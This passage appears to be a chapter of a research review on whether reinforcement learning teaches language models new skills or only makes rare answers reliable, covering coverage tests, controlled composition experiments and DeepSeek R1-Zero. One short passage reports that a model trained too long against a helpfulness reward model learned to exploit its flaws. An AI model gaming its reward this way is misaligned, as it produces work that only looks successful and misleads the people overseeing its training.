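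More training of the same kind soon yields little improvement. In *BroRL* (2025), further ProRL training raised the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08, but the score then fell to 62.02. Sampling 512 answers per problem raised it to 62.85. Sampling more answers finds more rare successes, but here it raised the score by only about one point.

### What ProRL gained and lost

Wu and colleagues retested ProRL on the puzzles that Nvidia had identified as hard for the starting model, and found that the starting model often wrote answers in a form the checking program rejected. On questions about dice, the program required a plain fraction such as 3/8, but the model wrote fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting code. ProRL was trained on Reasoning Gym and generally used the required format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions, made the program accept more forms and sampled up to 16,384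 answers per question.

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| ARC-1D (find the rule behind rows of digits) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| BoxNet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
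| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The starting model solved no dice questions within four attempts but solved them all within 8,192, and the results for graph colouring were nearly the same. On these two puzzles, ProRL improved single-attempt accuracy enormously, but mostly by sharpening, which means making rare correct answers reliable. BoxNet and ARC-1D are better candidates for expansion, because the ProRL-trained model was still clearly ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts. On family relationships and leg counting, ProRL reduced coverage.

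Wu and colleagues also compared ProRL with its starting model question by question on standard tests of mathematics, science, programming and factual knowledge. They gave each model 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question on the other tests. The first version of ProRL solved 36 questions that the starting model had missed, but missed 163 that the starting model had solved. The second version gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics, and lost 175.

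These totals exaggerate the imbalance between losses and gains. The starting model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, so ProRL had about three times as many questions to lose as to gain. The second version lost 6.8% of the questions the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had missed. The totals also leave out Reasoning Gym, which provides ProRL's best evidence for expansion. And a question with a very low success rate can, by chance, be solved in one set of samples and missed in the next.

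Still, losses exceeded gains in all the other models that Wu and colleagues tested, though only slightly in the larger ones. AceReason-Nemotron-14B gained 8 questions and lost 23. The researchers also compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset. With 256 attempts on Minerva, fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. DAPO was ahead at one attempt. The starting model could therefore learn to solve more of these questions, but it learned from written solutions and not from rewards.

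### A test made of problems the models fail

If a model solves none of the problems on a test before training, any it solves afterward are gains. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built such a test by filtering 53,682 problems from two public collections. They removed multiple-choice questions, problems that needed a figure and problems whose answers weren't whole numbers. They then discarded every problem that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B solved within 16 attempts and randomly sampled the rest. To guard against errors in the answer key, they kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-mini, two stronger OpenAI models, reproduced the listed answer.

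Each of 21 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, attempted the remaining 184 problems 1,024 times. The full test consists of the 181 problems on which at least one model failed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat 11 of the models as base models, and all 11 failed on the same 41 problems. The problems cover ordinary high-school topics, and none of the 41 rates above 6.5 out of 10 in estimated difficulty for people.

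For each trained model, the researchers then counted how many of its starting model's failures it could solve within 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Method | Problems the starting model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| ProRL, first version | RL | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| ProRL, second version | RL | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RL | 99 | 21 (21%) |
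| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Even the lower figures may overstate RL's effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every newly solved problem as expansion, but the starting model might have solved some of them with a second set of 1,024 attempts. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing the first set and a 64% chance of succeeding in the second. Selecting problems the model failed to solve will include many such cases. A proper control would rerun the starting model on these problems and subtract the ones it solves. Without that control, a gain of 5% to 10% could be mostly luck.

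Skywork's 21% is more promising. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that its developers sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and adjusted training to keep the answers varied. But RL again started from distilled models in both cases, so the test gives little evidence about RL on a raw base model. The distilled Qwen3 models started from different base models, and the researchers warn against a direct comparison. Still, the contrast agrees with the fine-tuning result on Minerva, which was that models of this size can learn to solve many of these problems if someone shows them how.

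### Easier steps and outside help

Some hard problems can be broken into easier versions, which lets a model work up to them without a teacher. *h1* (2025) does this with chains of grade-school mathematics problems, training on short chains before longer ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right 30% of the time. It completes an eight-step chain about once in 15,000 attempts, so GRPO almost never gets a signal. It completes a two-step chain 9% of the time, so a group of eight answers has a 53% chance of including a success. If practice on short chains raises its reliability to 80% per step, it will complete the eight-step chain 17% of the time, which is more than enough for training.

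In the *h1* experiments, better accuracy on single steps did not automatically carry over to long chains, and the model also needed practice at the longer lengths. Small gains in the reliability of each step may therefore improve results on a long research task less than multiplying them would suggest. Staged training also requires easier versions of a problem, which may not exist for a competition problem that depends on one unfamiliar idea.

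Adding worked examples to training prompts can also make early successes more likely. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, half the training prompts at first contain two solved examples, and that share falls steadily to zero. The model still writes its own answers and is rewarded for them. The largest proportional gain over GRPO alone came in Q, a language for financial databases that is rare in public code. The starting model solved none of the test problems in one attempt. GRPO alone reached 5.0%, and GRPO with examples during training reached 26.3%, with no examples in the test prompts.

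This run also had help from the starting model's extra pretraining on Q and from a reward that gave partial credit, so a program that passed two of its five tests earned 0.4. Partial credit directly addresses the zero-signal problem because failed answers can earn different rewards. But it requires a task with meaningful degrees of failure, and a mathematics problem with one final number has none. The results are also for single attempts only, so they don't establish that coverage grew.

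Cai and colleagues combine staged training with a teacher. In each of three rounds, they give the current model 256 attempts at every training problem and record when it first succeeds. They then pick 20 to 43 problems, including some that took the model more than 32 attempts and some that it never solved. A teacher model writes full solutions to these problems, and the current model trains on them before ordinary GRPO training on problems of suitable difficulty.

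They tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. The curriculum models solved 226 of those (42%) and, by subtraction, failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, which is a much better balance of gains and losses than ProRL's.

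The teacher's solutions bring in outside knowledge, so the result belongs to the loose version of the loop. The teacher supplied only between 60 and 103 solutions per model over all three rounds. So few examples can't teach much mathematics, but they can teach habits such as checking work halfway and considering a second method, both of which the teacher was told to do. Cai and colleagues compared the full curriculum only with the starting model and with ordinary RLVR. Training the model on its own rare successes instead of the teacher's solutions would show how much the teacher mattered.

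Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 16.7% in 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a slightly smaller model also distilled from R1, solved 53% in one attempt. A limit on answer length or a formatting mismatch could explain the difference. If so, part of the reported expansion may come from models learning to finish their answers and format them correctly.

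The round-by-round figures bear most directly on a loop. They count the training problems that each model failed to solve in 256 attempts.

| Model | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

The two Qwen2.5 models made nearly all their progress in the first round, even though the teacher kept supplying new solutions. Qwen3-8B continued to improve, but by less each round. Three rounds on a fixed set of problems are too few to establish a limit, and some of the newly solved problems were ones the teacher had explained, but the gains showed no sign of accelerating.

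### A missing skill or a very rare answer

Repeated failures can put an upper limit on a model's chance of solving a problem, but they cannot show that the chance is zero. If a model fails k independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The limit is 1.2% after 256 failures, 0.29% after 1,024 and 0.018% after 16,384. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it has some chance of producing any solution that fits within the length limit.

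The sampling settings can nevertheless make a solution unreachable. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to the token that begins the right approach and 99% to one that begins a wrong approach. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens and would cut that 1% to about 0.05%. They also used a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to make up 95% of the probability, so the sampler would discard the right token. The model would then fail even in a million attempts at a problem it could solve about once in 100 under looser settings. Cheng and colleagues used the same settings by default.

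Cheng and colleagues looked for new methods more directly by comparing how the base and RL-trained models solved 240 questions, with 16 answers per model to each question. The RL-trained model used fewer methods per question on average (2.66 against 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. In one programming task, all the base model's answers compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a method is new, because a method the base model uses 10% of the time has a 19% chance of not appearing in them. The base model also used binary search, a textbook technique, on other questions.

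In their mathematical model, which separates choosing a strategy from executing it, coverage can grow without any new strategy. If the base model picks the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. Training that makes the strategy 100 times as common raises that chance to nearly 100%. This would count as expansion on a coverage test, although the base model already had the strategy.

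Wu and colleagues' perplexity measurements also suggest that the questions ProRL gained were close to what the starting model could already solve. They measured the starting model's perplexity on solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, where lower perplexity means the model gives a solution higher probability. On OlympiadBench, the perplexity was 1.51 for questions that only the starting model solved, 1.65 for those that only ProRL solved, and 5.98 for those that neither solved. After ProRL's training, the perplexity for questions that neither solved rose to 9.55, so correct solutions to the hardest questions had become less likely. The 1.65 figure rests on very few questions, since the first version of ProRL gained only three on that test.

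BoxNet is the hardest case to explain as RL making rare answers common. The starting model's coverage rose by 2.4 points when the number of attempts per question doubled to 8,192, and by only 1.3 points when it doubled again to 16,384. Even at 2.4 points per doubling, the model would need more than a million attempts per question to match ProRL's 49%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could often perform the separate operations but rarely combined them without a mistake, and that RL made the combination reliable. Whether that counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition, but RL produced solutions that a strict loop could not, in practice, have found by sampling the starting model.

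If a model never solves a problem in k attempts, that is therefore evidence that its probability of success is low, but it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a skill. Training on some problems can also make others solvable, so the base model's coverage isn't a fixed limit. But without a teacher, such gains have been modest and uneven, and they have often come with larger losses elsewhere. Coverage tests on public mathematics and puzzles can't settle whether RL builds skills, because nobody knows exactly what the starting model learned in pretraining. Settling the question requires tasks where researchers control which skills the model has already seen.

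## Controlled experiments on whether RL teaches new skills

Outside researchers cannot inspect the pretraining data of public models such as Qwen and Llama. If a model starts to solve a type of problem during RL, it may have learned the method then, or it may have learned it from hundreds of worked examples in pretraining but rarely used it. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inventing a task that no existing text describes, or by training a small model from scratch on text they generated.

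Such experiments can also separate elementary skills from the ability to combine them. Someone may know how to square a number and how to add 3, but still make mistakes when asked to do both in a given order. RL is better suited to teaching the combination than the elementary skills, because a model that already has the skills will sometimes combine them correctly by chance and earn a reward. It is much less likely to discover a missing skill by chance.

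### Invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short Python functions that transform strings, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts marks around every character, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives "«a»«b»". The opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»", because the marks separate the repeated characters. A model can only answer reliably if it knows what both functions do and applies the inner one first. Level 1 problems use one function, Level 2 problems nest two, and the tests go up to Level 8.

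The researchers first taught the single functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through post-training. They showed it the code of one function at a time and had it work out the outputs. They kept about 116,000 correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these prompts and answers, so that it had to remember what each function did. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning.

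In the second stage, the prompts contained only function names. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained models on problems built from one group, and tested them on problems built from the other, so the models could not pass by remembering combinations from training.

RL on single functions brought accuracy to about 90% at Level 1, but it stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero beyond that. RL that included two-function problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, although the model had never trained on more than two nested functions. Accuracy still fell quickly as more functions were nested. A model that got each function right 90% of the time and lost nothing in combining them would score 73% at Level 3 and 66% at Level 4. Part of the shortfall is probably because several of the functions lengthen the strings, which makes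 later steps harder.

The types of error also changed. Yuan and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the answers at Level 3. Before training on combinations, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After RL on two-function problems, no answer ignored it, 28.1% were correct, and the most common error was misapplying a single function.

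A second copy of the model trained on the same two-function problems with several rounds of rejection fine-tuning, and its Level 3 accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. Both methods used only the model's own answers and the same check, so outside information cannot explain the difference. RL also makes wrong answers less likely and draws new samples after every small update, whereas rejection fine-tuning only imitates correct answers collected in large batches. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 20, and the experiment doesn't establish which of these differences mattered. A strict loop may use either method, but on this task the model learned to combine functions only with RL.

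Practice at combining string functions also helped with a different task, Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number using each given number at most once. For example, it can reach 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the elementary skills for both tasks and then applied RL to string problems only. Accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17% to 35%, compared with about 20% when the RL covered only single string functions. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the elementary Countdown skills failed completely.

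### How new the combining skill was

On the harder problems, the string experiment gave the opposite result to the Tsinghua study's crossing curves. At Level 5, the RL-trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. At Levels 1 and 2, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as in the Tsinghua study. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that the Tsinghua result comes from testing on problems that base models can already solve, which leaves RL little to add.

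That explanation works well for MATH500, where Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96% of the problems within 256 attempts each. It works less well for Omni-MATH, because the base model missed 31% of those problems and RL still added almost nothing. The missed problems may have required knowledge the model lacked, or the training problems may not have rewarded the right combinations. Public data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

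Combining functions also may not have been new to Llama. Nested function calls are common in public code, and Llama was presumably trained on many of them. The first stage then trained the model on some 116,000 answers to problems with exactly one function each, which may have taught it to apply only one. If so, RL partly restored a skill that the fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original Llama on nested problems, with the code visible in the prompt, would show how well it could combine functions before either stage.

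Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much help a model needs before RL can teach it to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the model still almost always failed when a solution needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training that never rewards combining skills, and their own run on single functions failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their explanation, reporting that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

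*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the string experiment. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a system of arithmetic on a limited set of numbers. RL on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. If the fine-tuning had covered only single calculations, RL produced no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately. Differences in the training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began RL with two-function problems, which their model sometimes solved. A model that has never chained two calculations may fail every chain of three to five, leaving GRPO no correct answers to reinforce.

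Even successful training can leave models weak at particular combinations of skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models through RL on Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and with unfamiliar tree shapes. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the calculation nested on the right-hand side, such as a − (b ÷ (c − d)), even when the depth was the same, a weakness that an average score for combining skills would hide.

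### Models with a known pretraining history

Yuan and colleagues controlled the task but not Llama's earlier training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own models, so they knew every problem in the training data. (Xiang Yue, the third author, is not the Yang Yue of the Tsinghua study.) The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. In one problem, a city has three public high schools, the same number of elementary schools and two medical schools, for a total of eight schools. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about zoo animals or a film festival.

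The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. An attempt counted as correct only if a program confirmed every step as well as the final answer, so lucky guesses could not inflate the scores.

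Zhang and colleagues then ran RL on about 200,000 problems from one range of difficulty at a time. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had not seen in pretraining or RL. The reward soon stopped rising when the training problems all lay within the pretraining range or had 17 to 20 operations. They conclude that RL adds coverage when it trains on problems at the model's "edge of competence", which the model usually fails but sometimes solves.

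Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the process. As the model improves, problems that were once too hard become manageable and can serve as the next training set. A loop confined to post-training would work in much this way, but they did not test the repetition. Cai and colleagues ran several rounds on larger models, with a teacher's help, and their gains mostly shrank from one round to the next.

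### How much the base model must already know

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data about one setting. Pretraining included zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations, but only two-operation school problems. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths.

| School problems in pretraining | Result of RL on school problems |
|---|---|
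| None | little or no transfer |
| 0.1% | little or no transfer |
| 1% | strong transfer, up to 20 operations |
| 10% | strong transfer, up to 20 operations |

With enough exposure, pass@128 on school problems rose by as much as 60 points. The model had never seen a long school problem before RL, so it must have combined the long calculations it knew from zoo problems with the vocabulary it knew from short school problems. RL could build on exposure equal to 1% of this pretraining run, or about 100 million tokens, but it could not make up for having only a tenth of that.

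The share of school problems needed in pretraining depends on their lengths and on the RL data, so 1% is not a general threshold. When the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of lengths, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if RL used no school problems. When short school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, the model improved little if school problems were 1% or less of the RL data, but its pass@128 on them rose by more than 76 points if they were 10%.

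Zhang and colleagues kept the RL stage fixed and varied the share of pretraining problems near the top of the pretraining difficulty range. RL added the most when that share was 20%, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, RL added less, but the model was better both before and after RL. In a loop confined to post-training, a large gain from RL may simply mean that the base model had gaps that were easy to fill.

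Zhang and colleagues also tested whether midtraining, here extra next-token training at the edge of the model's competence, could replace some of the RL when total compute was held constant. A mix of the two generally gave the best single-attempt accuracy, but on the hardest problems RL alone reached the highest pass@128 once the budget was large enough. So within the range these models could learn, RL taught some things better than midtraining would have with the same compute.

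### RL at successive points in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then separately trained each copy with RL alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by RL, and compared the results.

RL worked surprisingly early. After four billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, and direct RL raised this to about 18%. From ten billion tokens onwards, direct RL did about as well as fine-tuning followed by RL, although it used no worked solutions.

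The order of training also affected performance over several attempts. Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When RL followed fine-tuning, pass@1 kept rising but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues infer that RL expands a base model's abilities, and that sharpening appears only after supervised fine-tuning has shown the model solutions to the same questions.

Thirty-two attempts are too few to support such a strong conclusion, since the base models in the Tsinghua study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the RL-trained models. If RL makes a model reliable on a problem that the base model solves in 0.5% of attempts, the gain looks like expansion at 32 attempts, but the base model had a 99% chance of solving the problem within 1,024.

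The Tsinghua study also contradicts the claim that sharpening requires a separate fine-tuning stage. Most of its mathematics models went straight from a base model to RL and still lost their lead over the base model when both were allowed many attempts. Both results could hold if Qwen's developers had already included many worked solutions in the later part of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a midtraining stage is a likely reason Qwen models respond to RL so much better than Llama models. A finished Qwen base model may then resemble Bansal and colleagues' fine-tuned models more than their early copies.

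The earliest results were also fragile. *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), a previous write-up of the project, reports the best of four RL runs on each early copy, each with a different random seed. Two runs from the copy at four billion tokens had almost identical training rewards, but one improved greatly on GSM8K, while the other barely improved with one attempt per problem and got worse with 32. An agent that judged its experiments by training reward would not have noticed the difference.

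On the harder competition problems of MATH, direct RL still did worse than fine-tuning followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. They first used a larger model, with four billion parameters, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it improved the smaller model. They then kept the model at one billion parameters and mixed in another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. This made the gains from RL much larger, and direct RL matched supervised fine-tuning on MATH.

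Bansal and colleagues conclude that the choice of pretraining data matters more to RL's success than model size. Their comparison is somewhat tilted towards data, because the larger model was trained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, well below the 20 that a common rule recommends, while the smaller one was trained on 50 or 60. Some of the added text was also solutions to MATH-style problems, so it closely matched the test. Within those limits, adding ten billion well-chosen tokens changed what RL could achieve while adding three billion parameters did not, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results on school problems.

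### From small models to large ones

Some evidence supports the general pattern in larger models and on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems into chains, in which the answer to one problem becomes a number in the next. The models were trained on chains of two problems and then tested on chains of three. The table gives average accuracy over eight answers.

| Parameters | RL on ordinary problems | RL including chains of two |
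|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice at combining problems therefore carries over to longer chains in models 300 times the size of those in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But the scores are not evidence of expansion, because models trained on ordinary problems already solved 40% to 70% of the chains, and greater reliability could account for the whole gain. ProRL's gain on BoxNet, which Wu and colleagues also attribute to better combining, is probably the closest public parallel to the string experiment.

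The exact figures from small models probably don't apply to large ones. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 1% of which is 59 billion. If a base model needs a fixed share of its training text to cover a subject before RL can build on it, many specialised subjects will fall short. If it needs a fixed amount, such as the 100 million tokens in the school experiment, large models will have seen enough text on far more subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model size and one amount of pretraining, so we can't tell from their data which is true. Larger models may also need fewer examples.

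Every string problem in these synthetic tasks specifies the functions it requires, and every word problem contains the facts needed to solve it. An agent researching a training recipe has to decide which ideas are relevant before it can combine them, and the number of possible combinations is far larger. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may not capture this kind of reasoning. The controlled experiments are good evidence that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has, but much weaker evidence about how far a large model could get by combining them.

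### A ceiling set by the parts

If RL can combine the skills a base model holds, then the base model's coverage underestimates the ceiling on a strict loop. Even a few skills can be combined in many ways. Yuan and colleagues' 25 functions make 625 ordered pairs and nearly 10 million sequences of five. With the right sequence of training problems, a model that starts out unable to nest two functions could learn to solve problems far beyond those it could first solve by repeated sampling. For AI research, the equivalent would be new combinations of known techniques, which account for much of ordinary progress.

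A missing skill does more damage in longer combinations, as does a research step that a model can never get right. A model that lacks one of the 25 functions fails 4% of single-function problems but 87% of random sequences of 50. RL is poorly suited to filling the gap. For example, one function rearranges the characters of a string by a fixed rule. Seven different letters have 5,040 possible orders, so a model that had never seen the rule would guess the right order about once in 5,040 random attempts, and a correct guess would give it the answer for that string but not the rule. Yuan and colleagues consider random exploration a very inefficient way to discover elementary skills, though they do not claim that a model must know them before RL begins.

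Other kinds of post-training can supply missing parts, as the first stage of the string experiment did. Llama read the definition of each function, produced its own training examples by following it, without answers from a stronger model, and then learned to work without the definition. However, the definitions came from outside, and Llama could use them only because it already understood Python. The functions counted as elementary in the experiment, but they were combinations of programming steps Llama already knew.

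An agent in a loose loop could do the same with a textbook or the manual for a new programming library. If a subject needs only about 100 million tokens, that is small compared with the 45 billion in Olmo 3's post-training. However, Zhang and colleagues added their examples during pretraining and did not test whether adding them later works as well. The agent would still have to work out which part was missing, which is rarely clear from failed attempts at a long task. It would also need a written explanation that the current model could follow. A few lines of code are enough to explain a string function, but nobody has written an equivalent definition of how to choose a promising experiment.

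## How far more RL compute has carried a single base model

The controlled experiments used small models and modest amounts of training, so they can't show how far RL takes a large base model when developers use much more compute. The best-documented public case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. That base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that RL raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training rewarded correct answers, as is usual, and also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places.

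The gain took little compute compared with pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the RL run at 100,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour), or 3.75% of DeepSeek's pretraining compute.

A fivefold rise in single-attempt accuracy is compatible with both sharpening and expansion, but DeepSeek's explanation is closer to sharpening. Guo and colleagues write that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough RL compute bring it out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, adds that the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text contained much worked reasoning, including many answers written by OpenAI's models and posted online by other people. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers deliberately. The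 answers helped the base model produce plausible solutions, and RL could then select the good ones. R1-Zero is therefore a strict run in its RL stage, but its base model had indirectly learned from other companies' models.

The choice of base model seems to have mattered a great deal. DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2.5-32B-Base, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work. That is about 31 points below R1-Zero. The two base models differ in both pretraining data and size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

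### What the later stages added

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in a single answer. DeepSeek made R1, the model it released for general use, by going back to the same base model and alternating fine-tuning with RL. This resembles what a loop confined to post-training would do if it restarted from the base model with a better recipe, except that people did the research.

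| Test | R1-Zero | After first fine-tuning | After first RL stage | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
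| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |

The whole pipeline gained less than two points over R1-Zero on AIME, lost nine on the Chinese olympiad and four on the science questions, and gained 16 on programming contests. The extra stages made the model more broadly useful but not much better at the mathematics R1-Zero had already learned.

DeepSeek also describes where it could not usefully spend more RL compute. It did little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. Another model supplied the reward for general helpfulness, and DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training taught the model being trained to exploit flaws in it. AI research has both problems, since it is slow to evaluate and its rewards are open to the same kind of exploitation.

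DeepSeek's next update, R1-0528, shows the effect of further post-training more clearly. The company says the May 2025 release kept the V3 base model and received more post-training compute. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, while its average answer grew from about 12,000 tokens to 23,000. For the following release, V3.1, DeepSeek trained the base model on roughly 840 billion more tokens, so later improvements no longer show what post-training can do with a fixed base.

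### Whether OpenAI's reasoning models shared a base

OpenAI may have used RL to improve a single base model even further. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the chip and AI industries, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 both started from GPT-4o. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Khatri and colleagues, citing OpenAI, note that RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If the two models started from the same weights, the improvement came almost entirely from post-training, and o1 was still well below any limit set by its base model. That would be stronger evidence for a loop confined to post-training than R1-Zero is, because it would show a company improving an already capable reasoning model without new pretraining.

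But two models said to share a base can still differ in what they learned before RL. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o on more text between the two, as DeepSeek did with V3. The o3 model may also have had better training problems and more practice with tools. The report therefore supports the claim that post-training has driven large gains at a leading company, but it doesn't establish how much one fixed set of pretrained weights can gain.

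### The shape of the curve

Single before-and-after scores don't show whether a run was still improving when it stopped. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, followed RL runs closely enough to fit a curve to them. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, 100,000 of them on one run, and describe the score R after an amount of compute C by

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

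R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The resulting curve, a sigmoid, rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens. The score is the average single-attempt accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems that the researchers held out from the collection of about 53,000 they used for training.

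For the longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted values are A = 64.5%, C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70. Suppose the model started at 30%. The formula then gives these scores:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the total gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.3% | 31.8% |
| 20,000 | 73.7% | 55.4% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 63.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 64.5% |

Going from 2,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours adds nearly 24 points. Going from 100,000 to a million adds less than one, with 50 times as much extra compute. Each tenfold increase late in training still closes about 98% of the remaining gap (it shrinks by a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50), but the gap is by then too small for this to add much.

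Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, and the second half of the run followed the prediction closely. The estimated asymptote hardly changed when they fitted the curve to different parts of the run.

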